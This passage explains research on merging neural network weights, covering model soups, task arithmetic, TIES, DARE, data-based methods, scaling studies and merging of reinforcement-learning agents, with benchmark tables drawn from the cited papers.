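Averaging can also combine separate fine-tuning runs. Developers often fine-tune the same base model many times for the same task with different settings, such as the learning rate or the order of the data, then keep only the best version. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) averages the versions instead.

A uniform soup is the plain average of all the models' weights. A greedy soup starts with the model that is most accurate on a held-out set of examples, then tries adding the others in order of accuracy. It keeps each one only if including it doesn't make the averaged model less accurate on that set. The result is at least as accurate as the best single model on the held-out examples, but it may be less accurate on new ones.

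Researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and captions, 72 times on ImageNet. They tested the resulting models on ImageNet and on five collections of less typical pictures, such as sketches.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average on the other five (%) | Models to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 | 1 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 | 1 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 | 1 |
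| Ensemble of all models | 81.19 | 50.77 | 72 |

On ImageNet, the uniform soup was slightly worse than the best single model because some of the 72 runs it averaged had gone badly. Both soups were about three points better than that model on the less typical pictures. A greedy soup of a much larger image model reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time, compared with 90.78% for the best single version.

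Wortsman and colleagues also found that averaging two models helped more when fine-tuning had moved them away from the base model in more different directions. But very high learning rates could move models too far apart to average well.

In Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, the two kinds of averaging come together. The team starts several training runs from one checkpoint, averages the best K checkpoints within each run, then averages the results across the N runs. For a quadratic loss, the expected excess loss is

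B + V₁/(N × Kₑ) + V₂/N

V₁ comes from jitter within a run, and averaging K correlated checkpoints reduces it as much as averaging Kₑ independent ones would. V₂ comes from differences between runs that persist throughout each run, such as those due to its settings. Averaging more checkpoints from one run can't reduce V₂, but adding runs can. B is the error that the runs share on average, so averaging can't remove it.

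On a model with 7.9 billion weights, the best average of checkpoints from a single run scored 68.55. Averaging across several runs that split the same number of training tokens scored 68.72, and averaging across three full-length runs scored 68.96. To check that the gain didn't come just from having more checkpoints to choose from, Huang and colleagues compared the best twelve from one run with the best six from each of two, drawn from equally large pools. The two-run average did better at every training length they compared. The gains are small, and the best scores came from averaging about ten to sixteen checkpoints in total.

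### Averaging as a form of training

Lee and Ngo (2025), in *On Defining Neural Averaging*, show that making a soup is equivalent to a simple kind of training in which models take the place of data. Let x be the merged weights and ξ the weights of one parent. The loss is half the squared distance between them, apart from a term that doesn't depend on x:

f(x) = ½(‖x − ξ‖² − ‖ξ‖²)

The slope of this loss is x − ξ, so each step of gradient descent moves x towards a parent. If the step sizes are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, one pass through the parents gives their plain average. With parents at 2, 6 and 10, the first step moves x to 2. The second moves it halfway from 2 to 6, to reach 4. The third moves it a third of the way from 4 to 10, to reach 6, which is the average of the three parents.

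A soup is then one pass of one algorithm, and other algorithms might do better. Lee and Ngo make several passes and use optimisers such as AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. They call this amortized model ensembling, although only one network remains. The merging steps use no data, but ranking the parents and choosing good settings still require it.

To test it, they fine-tuned 30 small image models on CIFAR-10, leaving some of its ten classes out of each model's training, then merged all 30. The table shows percentage accuracy on all ten classes. The greedy soup depends on the order in which models are added, and the table shows the better of two orders.

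| Classes each model saw | Best single model | Uniform soup | Greedy soup | Lee and Ngo's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 87.99 | 98.81 | 89.16 | 98.88 |
| 5 | 49.65 | 96.64 | 95.19 | 97.09 |
| 4 | 39.78 | 94.88 | 80.73 | 95.46 |
| 3 | 29.89 | 84.77 | 66.26 | 88.28 |
| 2 | 20.00 | 61.18 | 62.91 | 66.16 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 21.76 | 22.45 | 23.22 |

Lee and Ngo's method beat the uniform soup every time, by up to five points. Its figures come from the best-performing settings, so some of the smaller leads could be due to selection. More strikingly, the uniform soup combined models that had each seen only five classes into one that recognised all ten with 97% accuracy. Noise reduction alone can't explain that result.

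But these models all started from the same pre-trained network, which could already pick out useful features in pictures, and they all learned to sort pictures into the same ten classes. Averaging also stopped working well when each model was trained on only one class. Such a model can get a perfect training score by always giving the same answer, so it learns little that is worth merging.

### A merged checkpoint as a teacher

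Averaging can also help while an agent is still learning. Reinforcement learning is hard for agents that act over many steps, because a reward at the end doesn't show which steps were good. An earlier method, GTR, uses GPT-4o to correct the agent's reasoning at every step, which is slow and expensive. *GTR-Turbo* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces GPT-4o with a merge of the agent's own past checkpoints.

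One method saves the agent's weights after each update and merges all the checkpoints so far. The agent then earns extra reward when the merged model gives its reasoning high probability. This reward covers only the reasoning, so the agent stays free to try different actions. When the agent also had to copy the merged model's actions, it explored less and did worse.

The agent was a model with 7 billion weights that handles text and images. One task was a card game in which players combine the numbers on cards to make 24. The agent won 22% of games before reinforcement learning. With ordinary reinforcement learning, its reasoning became repetitive and its success rate fell to 3.5%. Its success rate was 44.5% with GTR and 53.5% with the merged teacher. The merged teacher also cut training time from 191 hours to 89, and the extra cost from about $308 to $115. On simulated household tasks, it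 did only about as well as GTR, with 15% success against 16%.

Wei and colleagues found that the merged model was steadier and more successful than the current agent, so it could correct some of the agent's lapses. Merging added nothing beyond what the agent had already learned or discovered through trial and error. The team warns that the method can fail if the agent's initial success rate is below about 5%, and that the agent then needs a stronger outside teacher.

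Except in Lee and Ngo's experiment, the parents in all these methods learned the same thing, so the results are weak evidence about combining agents that differ. Suppose the best value of a weight is 5 for one agent's task and −5 for another's, and each agent has reached its best value. Their average is 0, which with h = 2 has an excess loss of 25 on each task. Averaging more checkpoints of each agent doesn't reduce this loss, because the distance between 5 and −5 comes from the difference between the tasks, not from noise.

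## How are models fine-tuned for different tasks merged?

A plain average of models fine-tuned for different tasks dilutes what each model learned. In an average of two models, each contributes half of the change that fine-tuning made to its weights, and in an average of eight, each contributes only an eighth. Most methods for merging such models therefore work with these changes instead of the weights themselves.

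### Adding and subtracting task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call these changes task vectors. Their method, task arithmetic, adds the vectors τ₁ to τₙ together, multiplies the total by a scaling factor λ and adds the result to the base model's weights θ₀:

θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

If λ = 1/n, this is the plain average of the parents. A larger λ keeps more of each parent's change. The team chose λ by testing different values on held-out examples.

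"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" fine-tuned the image model CLIP separately on eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and classifying satellite pictures. It then subtracted the original weights from each fine-tuned model's weights to get a vector for each task. Adding two of these vectors to the original model gave, on average, 98.9% of the two specialists' accuracy. With all eight vectors, the best merged model reached 91.2% of the specialists' accuracy. Vectors for different tasks were almost at right angles, which means fine-tuning had changed the weights in mostly unrelated directions. The main exceptions were similar tasks, such as two that both involved reading digits.

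Subtracting a task vector can suppress a behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic internet comments, and 57% of its outputs became toxic. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model cut that model's share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, and it predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect. Training the model directly to do badly on toxic text eliminated the toxic outputs but ruined its ability to predict ordinary text.

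Subtraction doesn't always work this well. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), subtraction failed to reduce toxicity effectively in the larger Llama-2-7B, because the toxicity vector overlapped with the vectors for unrelated tasks. A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, and removing all of this one would have damaged the model's reasoning and general knowledge. The researchers used seven other fine-tuned models, trained on material such as physics books and Roman novels, to find the shared part. Subtracting only the rest reduced toxicity without that damage.

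Ilharco and colleagues also combined vectors to handle a task without labelled examples. To judge whether Amazon reviews are positive, they took the vector for judging Yelp reviews, added the vector for predicting Amazon text and subtracted the one for predicting Yelp text. With a mid-sized T5 language model, this raised accuracy on Amazon reviews from 90.8% to 92.7%, compared with 93.2% from training on labelled Amazon reviews. Other researchers have since applied the same arithmetic to personality traits and to agents trained by reinforcement learning.

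### Interference

Adding vectors works less well when they conflict. Suppose a network has only four weights, and fine-tuning it for tasks A and B changed them by the amounts in the first two rows.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector A | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Task vector B | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Plain average (λ = ½) | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0 |
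| Sum (λ = 1) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 |
| TIES | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0 |

The plain average keeps only a third of A's large change to weight 1, because B changed that weight in the opposite direction. The sum keeps more of that change but overshoots on weight 3, because it adds A's and B's nearly identical changes together.

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) traces interference to two causes. Parents change the same weight in opposite directions, and small changes that barely matter to one parent dilute important changes in another. The paper reports that a task vector works about as well when only its largest 20% of entries are kept and the rest are set to zero. Conflicting signs remained common among the large entries, and became more common as the number of parents rose from two to eleven.

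Their method, TIES, has three steps. It first trims each task vector to the entries largest in magnitude. In the example, keeping the three largest removes only the zeros. TIES then chooses a sign for each weight by adding up the remaining entries. The totals for the first three weights are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, so all three signs are positive. Finally, it averages only the entries with the chosen sign. This gives A's 0.9 for weight 1, B's 0.8 for weight 2, and the average of 0.4 and 0.5 for weight 3. TIES then multiplies the result by a scaling factor λ, as in task arithmetic.

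TIES applies A's full change to weight 1 and ignores B's, on the assumption that larger changes matter more. If B depends on its change of −0.3, the merged model will do worse at task B.

### Other methods that need only the weights

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, which sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. If p = 0.9, an entry of 0.001 has a 90% chance of becoming 0 and a 10% chance of becoming 0.01, so its expected value is still 0.001. Each neuron adds up many entries, so the random errors largely cancel.

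Yu and colleagues could remove 90% of the entries, and sometimes 99%, with little loss of performance. Without the rescaling, removing 30 or 40% noticeably hurt performance. When two models are merged, random dropping makes collisions rare, because with p = 0.9 only 1% of positions keep an entry from both. But DARE doesn't change the expected sum of the task vectors, so any benefit must come from how the changes are spread over the weights.

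DARE also requires the weight changes to be small. It gives each change δ a random error with a standard deviation of δ√(p/(1 − p)), which is 3δ when p = 0.9. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changed weights by less than 0.002. Continued pre-training changed them by around 0.03, which made the errors about fifteen times larger, and DARE stopped working.

Model Stock uses the angles between task vectors to decide how far to move from the base model. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, give its formula:

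merged weights = t × (average of the parents) + (1 − t) × θ₀, where t = n cos φ / (1 + (n − 1) cos φ)

Here φ is the average angle between the parents' task vectors, which Model Stock calculates separately for each layer. With two parents and cos φ = 0.5, t is ⅔, so the merge goes two thirds of the way from the base model to the parents' average. If the vectors are at right angles, cos φ and t are both 0, and the method returns the base model. Model Stock was designed for parents trained on the same task, where agreement between them is a sign of real improvement.

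Subspace methods treat the change fine-tuning makes to each layer as a matrix. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern responds to one direction in the layer's input and adds to one direction in its output, with a strength given by its singular value. Skorobogat, Roth and colleagues (2025) found in *Subspace-Boosted Model Merging* that a few patterns dominate when many image models are merged. In one layer, an individual task vector had about 25 effective patterns, while a merge of 14 vectors had fewer than five.

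Three methods try to correct this. If the strengths after a merge are 8, 3 and 1, Iso-C replaces them all with their average, 4. Subspace Boosting raises only the weak ones, to a level that depends on a threshold, and might give 8, 3 and 3. TSV-Merge keeps the strongest patterns from each parent's task vector and adjusts them so that they no longer overlap before adding them together.

### Methods that use data

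Data can show which weights matter to which task. Fisher-weighted averaging runs each parent on examples of its own task and measures how sensitive its output probabilities are to small changes in each weight. The average squared slope of the log-probability, called the Fisher information F, then serves as that weight's importance:

merged weight = (F₁θ₁ + F₂θ₂ + … + Fₙθₙ) / (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ)

If a weight is 2 in model A with an importance of 9, and 6 in model B with an importance of 1, the importance-weighted average is 2.4, while the plain average is 4. This method merges each weight separately, although the effect of one weight usually depends on others.

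RegMean works on whole layers. It looks for the merged layer W whose outputs are as close as possible to those of each parent's layer Wₜ, given the inputs Xₜ that the layer receives on that parent's task. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

W = (ΣXₜᵀXₜ)⁻¹ Σ(XₜᵀXₜWₜ)

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, and task A uses only the first while task B uses only the second. If model A's weights are (3, 1) and model B's are (1, 5), RegMean gives (3, 5), which exactly reproduces each model's outputs on its own task, whereas the plain average, (2, 3), reproduces neither. RegMean doesn't need the examples if the owner of each model supplies the matrix XₜᵀXₜ for every layer, but Yadav and colleagues point out that together these matrices are as large as the model.

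Evans, Etheridge and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection*, compare the final outputs instead. They give each row of each parent's change its own scaling factor. A row holds the weights into one neuron, so the merge can take one neuron mostly from A and another mostly from B. The factors are chosen to minimise

Σⱼ ‖f(xⱼ; θ₀ + D₁τ₁ + … + Dₙτₙ) − yⱼ‖²

where the xⱼ are calibration examples, yⱼ is the output of the parent that specialises in example j, and each matrix D holds one parent's factors. If the network's response to the change is close to linear, this is a convex quadratic problem, so a computer can find the best factors exactly. Task arithmetic, plain averaging and a row-by-row version of DARE all correspond to particular choices of the factors. The best choice therefore fits the calibration examples at least as well as any of them, within the linear approximation.

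The same analysis can show in advance how well a merge might do. Suppose a model has two outputs, and the base model's errors on two examples are (3, 0) and (0, 1). The total squared error is 10, and a merge that can correct only the first output can remove at most 9. In a short account for Oxford Mathematics, Evans says scaling rows may be the best practical choice when it can correct enough of the error, because finding the ideal directions takes much more computation.

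Evolutionary search finds a merging recipe by scoring a set of recipes on validation examples, keeping the best, then mixing and randomly altering them to produce new ones. *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses recipes that sort the matching layers of different parents into groups, and merges only layers in the same group. A statistical model that takes little compute predicts how well new recipes will score, so only the promising ones need a full test. The search keeps the recipes that no other recipe beats on both accuracy and storage. A small network then picks suitable layers for each input, so the final system needs more storage than a single ordinary merged model.

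The team's first experiments suggest why it helps to treat layers differently. In image models, merging harmed the multilayer perceptrons, which process each position separately, more than the attention layers, and it barely affected the normalisation layers.

| Method | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Task arithmetic, TIES, DARE | None with fixed settings; validation examples to tune them |
| Model Stock | None |
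| TSV-Merge, Iso-C, Subspace Boosting | None with fixed settings |
| Fisher-weighted averaging | Examples of each task, and the slopes computed on them |
| RegMean | Inputs to each layer, or summaries of them |
| Output-space projection | Calibration examples; the parents can supply the target outputs |
| Evolutionary search | Validation examples for every task, and many test runs |

### Merging specialists with separate tasks

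Most of these methods look good in tests where each parent has its own clearly defined task. Yadav and colleagues used validation examples to choose the settings for every method except plain averaging, which has none. On a large image model, plain averaging scored 79.6, task arithmetic 84.5 and TIES 86.0, while the separate specialists averaged 94.2 and a single model trained on all the tasks together scored 93.5. On a large T5 language model, plain averaging scored 59.6, task arithmetic 73.3 and TIES 76.9, while the specialists averaged 88.8.

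Evans and colleagues tested the methods that use data. They fine-tuned an image model for four tasks, changing one set of weights in one, four or all twelve of its blocks, and then merged the four versions. They also merged eight public adapters, each trained for a different language task on the same 7-billion-weight model. Both experiments used 200 calibration examples per task. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

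| Method | Images, 1 block | Images, 4 blocks | Images, 12 blocks | Language adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 95.2 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 94.7 |
| Output-space projection, matching probabilities | 89.7 | 94.9 | 94.2 | 90.3 |
| Output-space projection, squared error | 86.8 | 94.2 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| RegMean | 89.0 | 94.5 | 89.7 | 91.0 |
| Fisher-weighted averaging | 80.3 | 84.3 | 68.5 | 61.0 |
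| Plain average | 83.9 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 56.5 |
| Base model | 61.5 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 39.5 |

The figures for output-space projection come from adjusting the factors by gradient descent on the real network. The exact solution to the linear approximation scored only 79.8 with twelve blocks, because its errors built up from block to block. A closer fit to the specialists' outputs didn't guarantee higher accuracy. With twelve blocks, RegMean had a smaller squared error than the probability-matching method but was 4.5 points less accurate.

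Merging gets harder as more specialist models are added. Skorobogat and colleagues merged sets of 8, 14 and 20 image models, and tested each merged model on the tasks of all the models that went into it.

| Method | Smaller model: 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks | Larger model: 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 90.5 | 89.5 | 90.4 | 94.0 | 93.3 | 94.0 |
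| Task arithmetic | 69.7 | 65.0 | 60.3 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 74.0 |
| TIES | 73.6 | 67.6 | 63.1 | 85.6 | 79.3 | 75.6 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | 83.1 | 75.8 | 66.4 | 91.4 | 86.2 | 80.6 |
| Base model | 48.3 | 57.3 | 56.1 | 64.8 | 68.3 | 65.3 |

With 20 tasks, task arithmetic on the smaller model scored only 4.2 points higher than the base model, which had no special training. Subspace Boosting improved every merge in the table, but accuracy still fell as the number of tasks grew.

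Merging can also combine models with complementary abilities. In *Merge and Conquer*, Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026) continued pre-training base models on Basque, Galician, Catalan or Spanish text, using about 3.5 billion tokens for each language. They then merged these models with instruction-following versions of the same base. The merged models could follow instructions in the new languages, and one merge could combine several languages. A language community therefore needs to train the base model on its language only once, and can merge the result with each improved instruction-following version of that base.

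### Merging public models "in the wild"

People who download models from public sites usually can't choose parents with such clearly separate roles. Hitit and colleagues tested whether merging these models would improve general ability. For each of four base models (Llama with 3 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen with 4 and 8 billion), they collected twelve public fine-tuned checkpoints. The set for the smallest model included versions for mathematics, coding, safety, home automation and evaluating offers on the television show Shark Tank.

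They drew fifteen random sets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 checkpoints for each base model, and also merged all twelve. They used the same sets for every merging method and tested each merged model on sixteen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Fine-tuning alone had usually lowered these scores, with only a quarter of the individual checkpoints beating their base model and the average checkpoint scoring 1.11 percentage points below it. The table shows the average change from the base model in percentage points.

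| Method | 2 parents | 4 parents | 8 parents | 12 parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.87 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −2.55 | +0.43 | +1.07 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.22 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.00 | −2.36 |
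| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −2.70 | −5.36 |

Task arithmetic beat the base model in 49% of merges of two checkpoints, 88% of merges of four and every merge of six or more. When all twelve checkpoints were merged, its gains ranged from 0.74 points on the larger Qwen model to 1.56 on the larger Llama model. Hitit and colleagues conclude that only task arithmetic gives reliable improvements. TIES with Subspace Boosting was nearly as consistent in merges of six or more checkpoints, but gained only about a third of a point.

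The winning method was plain averaging. Hitit and colleagues used a software setting that divides the sum of the task vectors by the number of parents, and they set the scaling factor λ to 1. When they turned the setting off, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose. The task vectors were nearly at right angles, and the average of twelve such vectors of equal length is about 29% (1/√12) as long as each one. Averaging therefore kept the merged model close to the base and cancelled much of what was unique to each checkpoint, including harmful changes. Any improvement that the checkpoints shared would have remained.

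The angles also explain why Model Stock had a tiny effect, since it stays near the base model when the parents' vectors point in different directions. TIES discards the small and opposing entries that would otherwise cancel, so its merged changes grew quickly with λ and did more damage. It did best at λ = 0.1, where it hardly changed the base model. TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights much further than the other methods, which probably explains their losses. The study kept λ at 1 for both, and a smaller value might have helped.

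It is less clear whether merging beat the best single checkpoint. Hitit and colleagues report that merging four or more checkpoints with task arithmetic usually beat it for three of the base models, but never for the larger Llama model. However, 75% of the smaller Qwen model's individual checkpoints scored above the score reported for its best one, which is impossible if the reported score is right. The gains over the base models don't depend on this comparison.

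### Model size and the number of parents

In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of merging on Google's PaLM-2 models of 1 to 64 billion weights. They made 384 merges of two to eight specialists. Larger models merged better, and more of them could be combined at once. Specialists made from an instruction-tuned model also merged better than those made directly from a pre-trained one. The choice of merging method mattered little at the largest sizes. Merging eight large specialists often produced a model that did better on unfamiliar tasks than one trained on all eight specialities together.

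Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, made 10,866 merges from models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They trained nine specialists at each size, five in branches of mathematics and the others in physics, chemistry, biology and coding. The average loss closely followed a simple formula:

loss = L∞(N) + A(N)/(k + b)

N is the size of the model, k is the number of parent models and b is a small constant. L∞ is the loss that merging approaches as parents are added, and A sets how much adding parents can reduce the loss. L∞ was lower for larger models. With nine parents, the average loss was 0.739 for the smallest model and 0.430 for one with 32 billion weights.

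If b is 0, five parents provide 90% of the improvement gained by going from one parent to nine. In the measurements, five parents provided about 85% and six provided 90%. Measuring the results with one, two and four parents was enough to predict the rest of the curve well. For models with 32 billion weights, the losses for plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE were within about 2% of each other by the time eight parents were merged.

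Averaging cancels variation among the parents, which explains both the 1/k term and the gain from averaging checkpoints. But here some of that variation is the specialists' distinctive knowledge. As more parents are added, the merge approaches the base model plus the change they share, and anything that only one specialist learned fades. These specialists probably had a lot in common, since they all learned from worked solutions written by the same model, DeepSeek-R1.

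Lower loss doesn't always mean better answers. On benchmark tests with Llama models, scores rose quickly up to about three merged models and then levelled off, and individual results were much noisier than the loss. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the formula applies to test scores.

### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Skorobogat and colleagues added a new task to the test with every new parent, so the merged model had more to do and its average accuracy fell. Wang and colleagues tested their mixed merges on all nine subjects, however many specialists each merge included, so adding a specialist could fill a gap, and the loss fell. Hitit and colleagues used the same general tests throughout, and a merge could do well on them while losing most of its parents' special skills.

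The parent models also differed. Wang and colleagues trained all nine of their main specialists in the same way, whereas unrelated people had made the public checkpoints for different purposes, and most had become worse at the general tests. To see whether clearer roles would help, Hitit and colleagues merged three mathematics models with three medical ones. The combined model did almost as well in each field as a merge of that field's three models alone, so adding the other field did little harm. But they compared it only with other merges, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the individual specialists' skill it kept.

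How strongly a merge should apply the parents' changes depends on the merge's purpose. If twelve task vectors are at right angles and each helps only its own task, averaging gives every task a twelfth of the change it needs, and a larger λ or a method such as Subspace Boosting can restore some of the rest. If many of the changes are harmful side effects, amplifying them makes the model worse. So Subspace Boosting's success on separate image tasks does not contradict its large losses on small sets of public language models.

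The methods also differ less in performance than the headline results suggest. In the in-the-wild study, the average scores of task arithmetic and TIES never differed by more than about a point, which fits the small differences in the scaling studies. The large losses came from subspace methods, which neither scaling study tested. The public checkpoints had at most 8 billion weights, and nobody has shown whether such mixed parents are easier to merge when they are larger.

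## Can specialist agents be merged into one generalist?

Merging specialist agents can produce a generalist that does nearly as well as each specialist in its own field. How close it comes depends on the model's size and the specialists' training. Most merges described so far joined models that had learned from recorded answers. Agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, which changes the weights in a different pattern and makes it much harder to train one model on everything at once.

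### Why developers train specialists separately

Joint training on recorded answers only requires pooling the data. In reinforcement learning, each kind of task also needs an environment where the agent can act and a grader that scores its attempts. A mathematics grader only has to compare an answer with the correct one, but a programming agent needs a sandbox to edit and run code, and a customer-service agent needs a simulated shop with simulated customers. Joint training has to run all of these together and combine quick tasks with slow ones.

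Separate training also lets teams work independently. In *MOPD*, a paper from Xiaomi and Peking University, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out that each specialist can have its own training settings and that a failed run for one skill doesn't disturb the others.

ByteDance took this route with UI-TARS-2, an agent that operates computers, phones and web browsers by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), the model has 230 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for each token. ByteDance ran several thousand virtual machines for desktop and phone tasks, and separate browser sandboxes for games. Grading also differed by task, with a script reading the score from each game and a language model comparing answers to research questions with reference answers. For general web tasks, which had no reference answer, UI-TARS-2 itself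 rated each attempt.

The developers judged that joint reinforcement learning on all the tasks would be unstable and too expensive. Instead, they started several separate runs from one fine-tuned checkpoint, including runs for finding information in a browser, general web tasks, games, and tasks that also allow tools such as a command line. They then took a weighted average of the resulting models.

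UI-TARS-2 completed 47.5% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of desktop work, and 73.3% of those in AndroidWorld, a similar test for phones. Across fifteen games it averaged about 60% of the human score. The developers report that merging preserved each specialist's performance, and that on tasks needing several skills the merged model came close to the best specialist for each task. But they don't give the specialists' scores alongside the merged model's, so readers can't tell how much performance was lost in merging.

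The developers also tried joint training on a smaller problem, in which the agent could look for information either by clicking alone or with extra tools. The jointly trained agent saw half as many examples of each approach as an agent trained on that approach alone, yet it beat the clicking-only agent at clicking-only tasks. The developers conclude that joint training transfers skills better than merging, but that merging costs less.

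### Signal dilution

Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, argue that plain averaging works poorly for agents trained by reinforcement learning. They studied three such agents that other researchers had made from the same model of 7 billion weights. One writes code, one chooses and calls software tools, and one uses a memory to answer questions about long documents. They found that training had changed 3.2% of the weights in the coding agent, 46.2% in the tool agent and 54.3% in the memory agent, counting a weight as changed if it had moved by more than 0.00001.

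If only the tool agent changed a particular weight, by 0.006, averaging that change with the other two agents' zeros reduces it to 0.002. Yuan and colleagues call this signal dilution. Averaging is a reasonable compromise when several agents have changed the same weight, but here it only weakens the tool agent's change.

To test this, the team added to the base model only the changes unique to one agent. This clearly improved the model's performance on that agent's tasks and barely affected its performance on the others. When they divided the same changes by three, much of the improvement disappeared.

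Their remedy, Reinforced Agent Merging, treats each weight according to how many agents changed it:

- if no agent changed it, the merged change is 0
- if only agent t changed it, the merged change is λₜ × (agent t's change)
- if two or more agents changed it, the merged change is the average over those agents

The factor λₜ makes up for what averaging takes away from an agent's shared changes by strengthening its unique ones:

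λₜ = 1 + r × min(ρₜ, α), where ρₜ = (number of agent t's shared changes) / (number of its unique changes)

The team set r to 0.1 and α to 2, so λₜ can't exceed 1.2. The last column of the table follows from the formula.

| Agent | Weights changed | Share of those changes unique to this agent | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.2% | 6.3% | 1.20 |
| Tool use | 46.2% | 40.8% | 1.15 |
| Memory | 54.3% | 47.5% | 1.11 |

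The 0.006 change that only the tool agent made therefore becomes about 0.0069. If the coding agent changed another weight by 0.006 and the memory agent changed it by 0.002, the merged change is 0.004.

Yuan and colleagues ran every model on twelve tests, four for each skill. In the table below, "right specialist" means using the coding agent for the coding tests, the tool agent for the tool tests and the memory agent for the memory tests. The "right specialist" average and the averages for each skill are calculated from the individual scores they report.

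| Model | Coding | Tool use | Memory | All twelve tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.3 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 48.70 |
| Right specialist for each test | 40.7 | 73.6 | 78.9 | 64.43 |
| Task arithmetic | 42.1 | 61.6 | 71.1 | 58.28 |
| DARE with task arithmetic (best earlier method) | 41.2 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 63.33 |
| Reinforced Agent Merging, all λ = 1 | 41.9 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 64.82 |
| Reinforced Agent Merging, with λ from the formula | 42.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 | 66.55 |

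One merged model therefore did at least as well as three specialists, each used where it was strongest. Its two-point lead is less certain, because half of it comes from a single tool test, on which the merged model scored 70.83 and the tool agent 58.33. Every score on that test is a multiple of 1/24, so it probably has only 24 questions, which would make the gap three questions. The team also tried five values of r on the same twelve tests and highlighted the best result.

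Signal dilution may not be the whole explanation either. Only 6.3% of the coding agent's changes were unique to it, so averaging had few such changes to dilute. The memory agent also did as well on the coding tests as the coding agent, so the merged model's coding skill could have come from either. TIES avoids dividing a lone change by three, yet its average score was only 60.02, perhaps because it discards small changes first.

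The method also worked on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, where the agents specialised in search, mathematics and tools. The merged model beat the specialists in mathematics and tool use and matched the search agent. But the experiments covered only models with 3 and 7 billion weights and at most three agents at a time. With more agents, more weights will be changed by several of them, and the method simply averages those changes. The formula for λ also assumes that all changes matter about equally.

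### Training one agent on one skill after another

The simplest alternative to merging is to keep training the same agent, one skill at a time. This requires only one set of environments at once, but new skills can overwrite old ones. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model first on mathematics, then on answering questions with a search tool, customer service for an online shop, and following instructions, in that order. They then tried several ways to repair the damage to earlier skills.

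| Model | Mathematics | Search | Customer service | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| After mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| After search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| After customer service | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| After instructions (final model) | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| Average of the four trained checkpoints | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
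| Final model, then distillation | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| Final model, then fine-tuning on specialists' attempts | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Shared model with one adapter per skill | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |
| Separate specialists | 25.8 | 49.9 | 33.2 | 86.2 |

Training on customer service removed most of the search skill the agent had learned and returned its mathematics performance to the base model's level. The last stage restored some of the search skill without any search training, so part of that skill had survived in the weights.

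Distillation gave the best balance of any repair that left a single set of weights. The merge did badly at customer service, but it was an equal average of the four checkpoints in the sequence rather than a merge of separate specialists. Only two of those checkpoints had any customer-service training, so averaging roughly halved the changes that this training had made. The adapters came closest to the specialists' performance by keeping the skills apart, with the system switching adapters according to the environment it is in.

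### Training on every skill together

Joint reinforcement learning is hard to organise, but it can save computing time. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares the options for a model with 4 billion weights and five skills: mathematics, coding, science, following instructions and using tools. The table gives average scores over nine tests.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.0 |
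| Right specialist for each test | 60.2 |
| Plain average of the specialists | 53.7 |
| TIES merge of the specialists | 61.0 |
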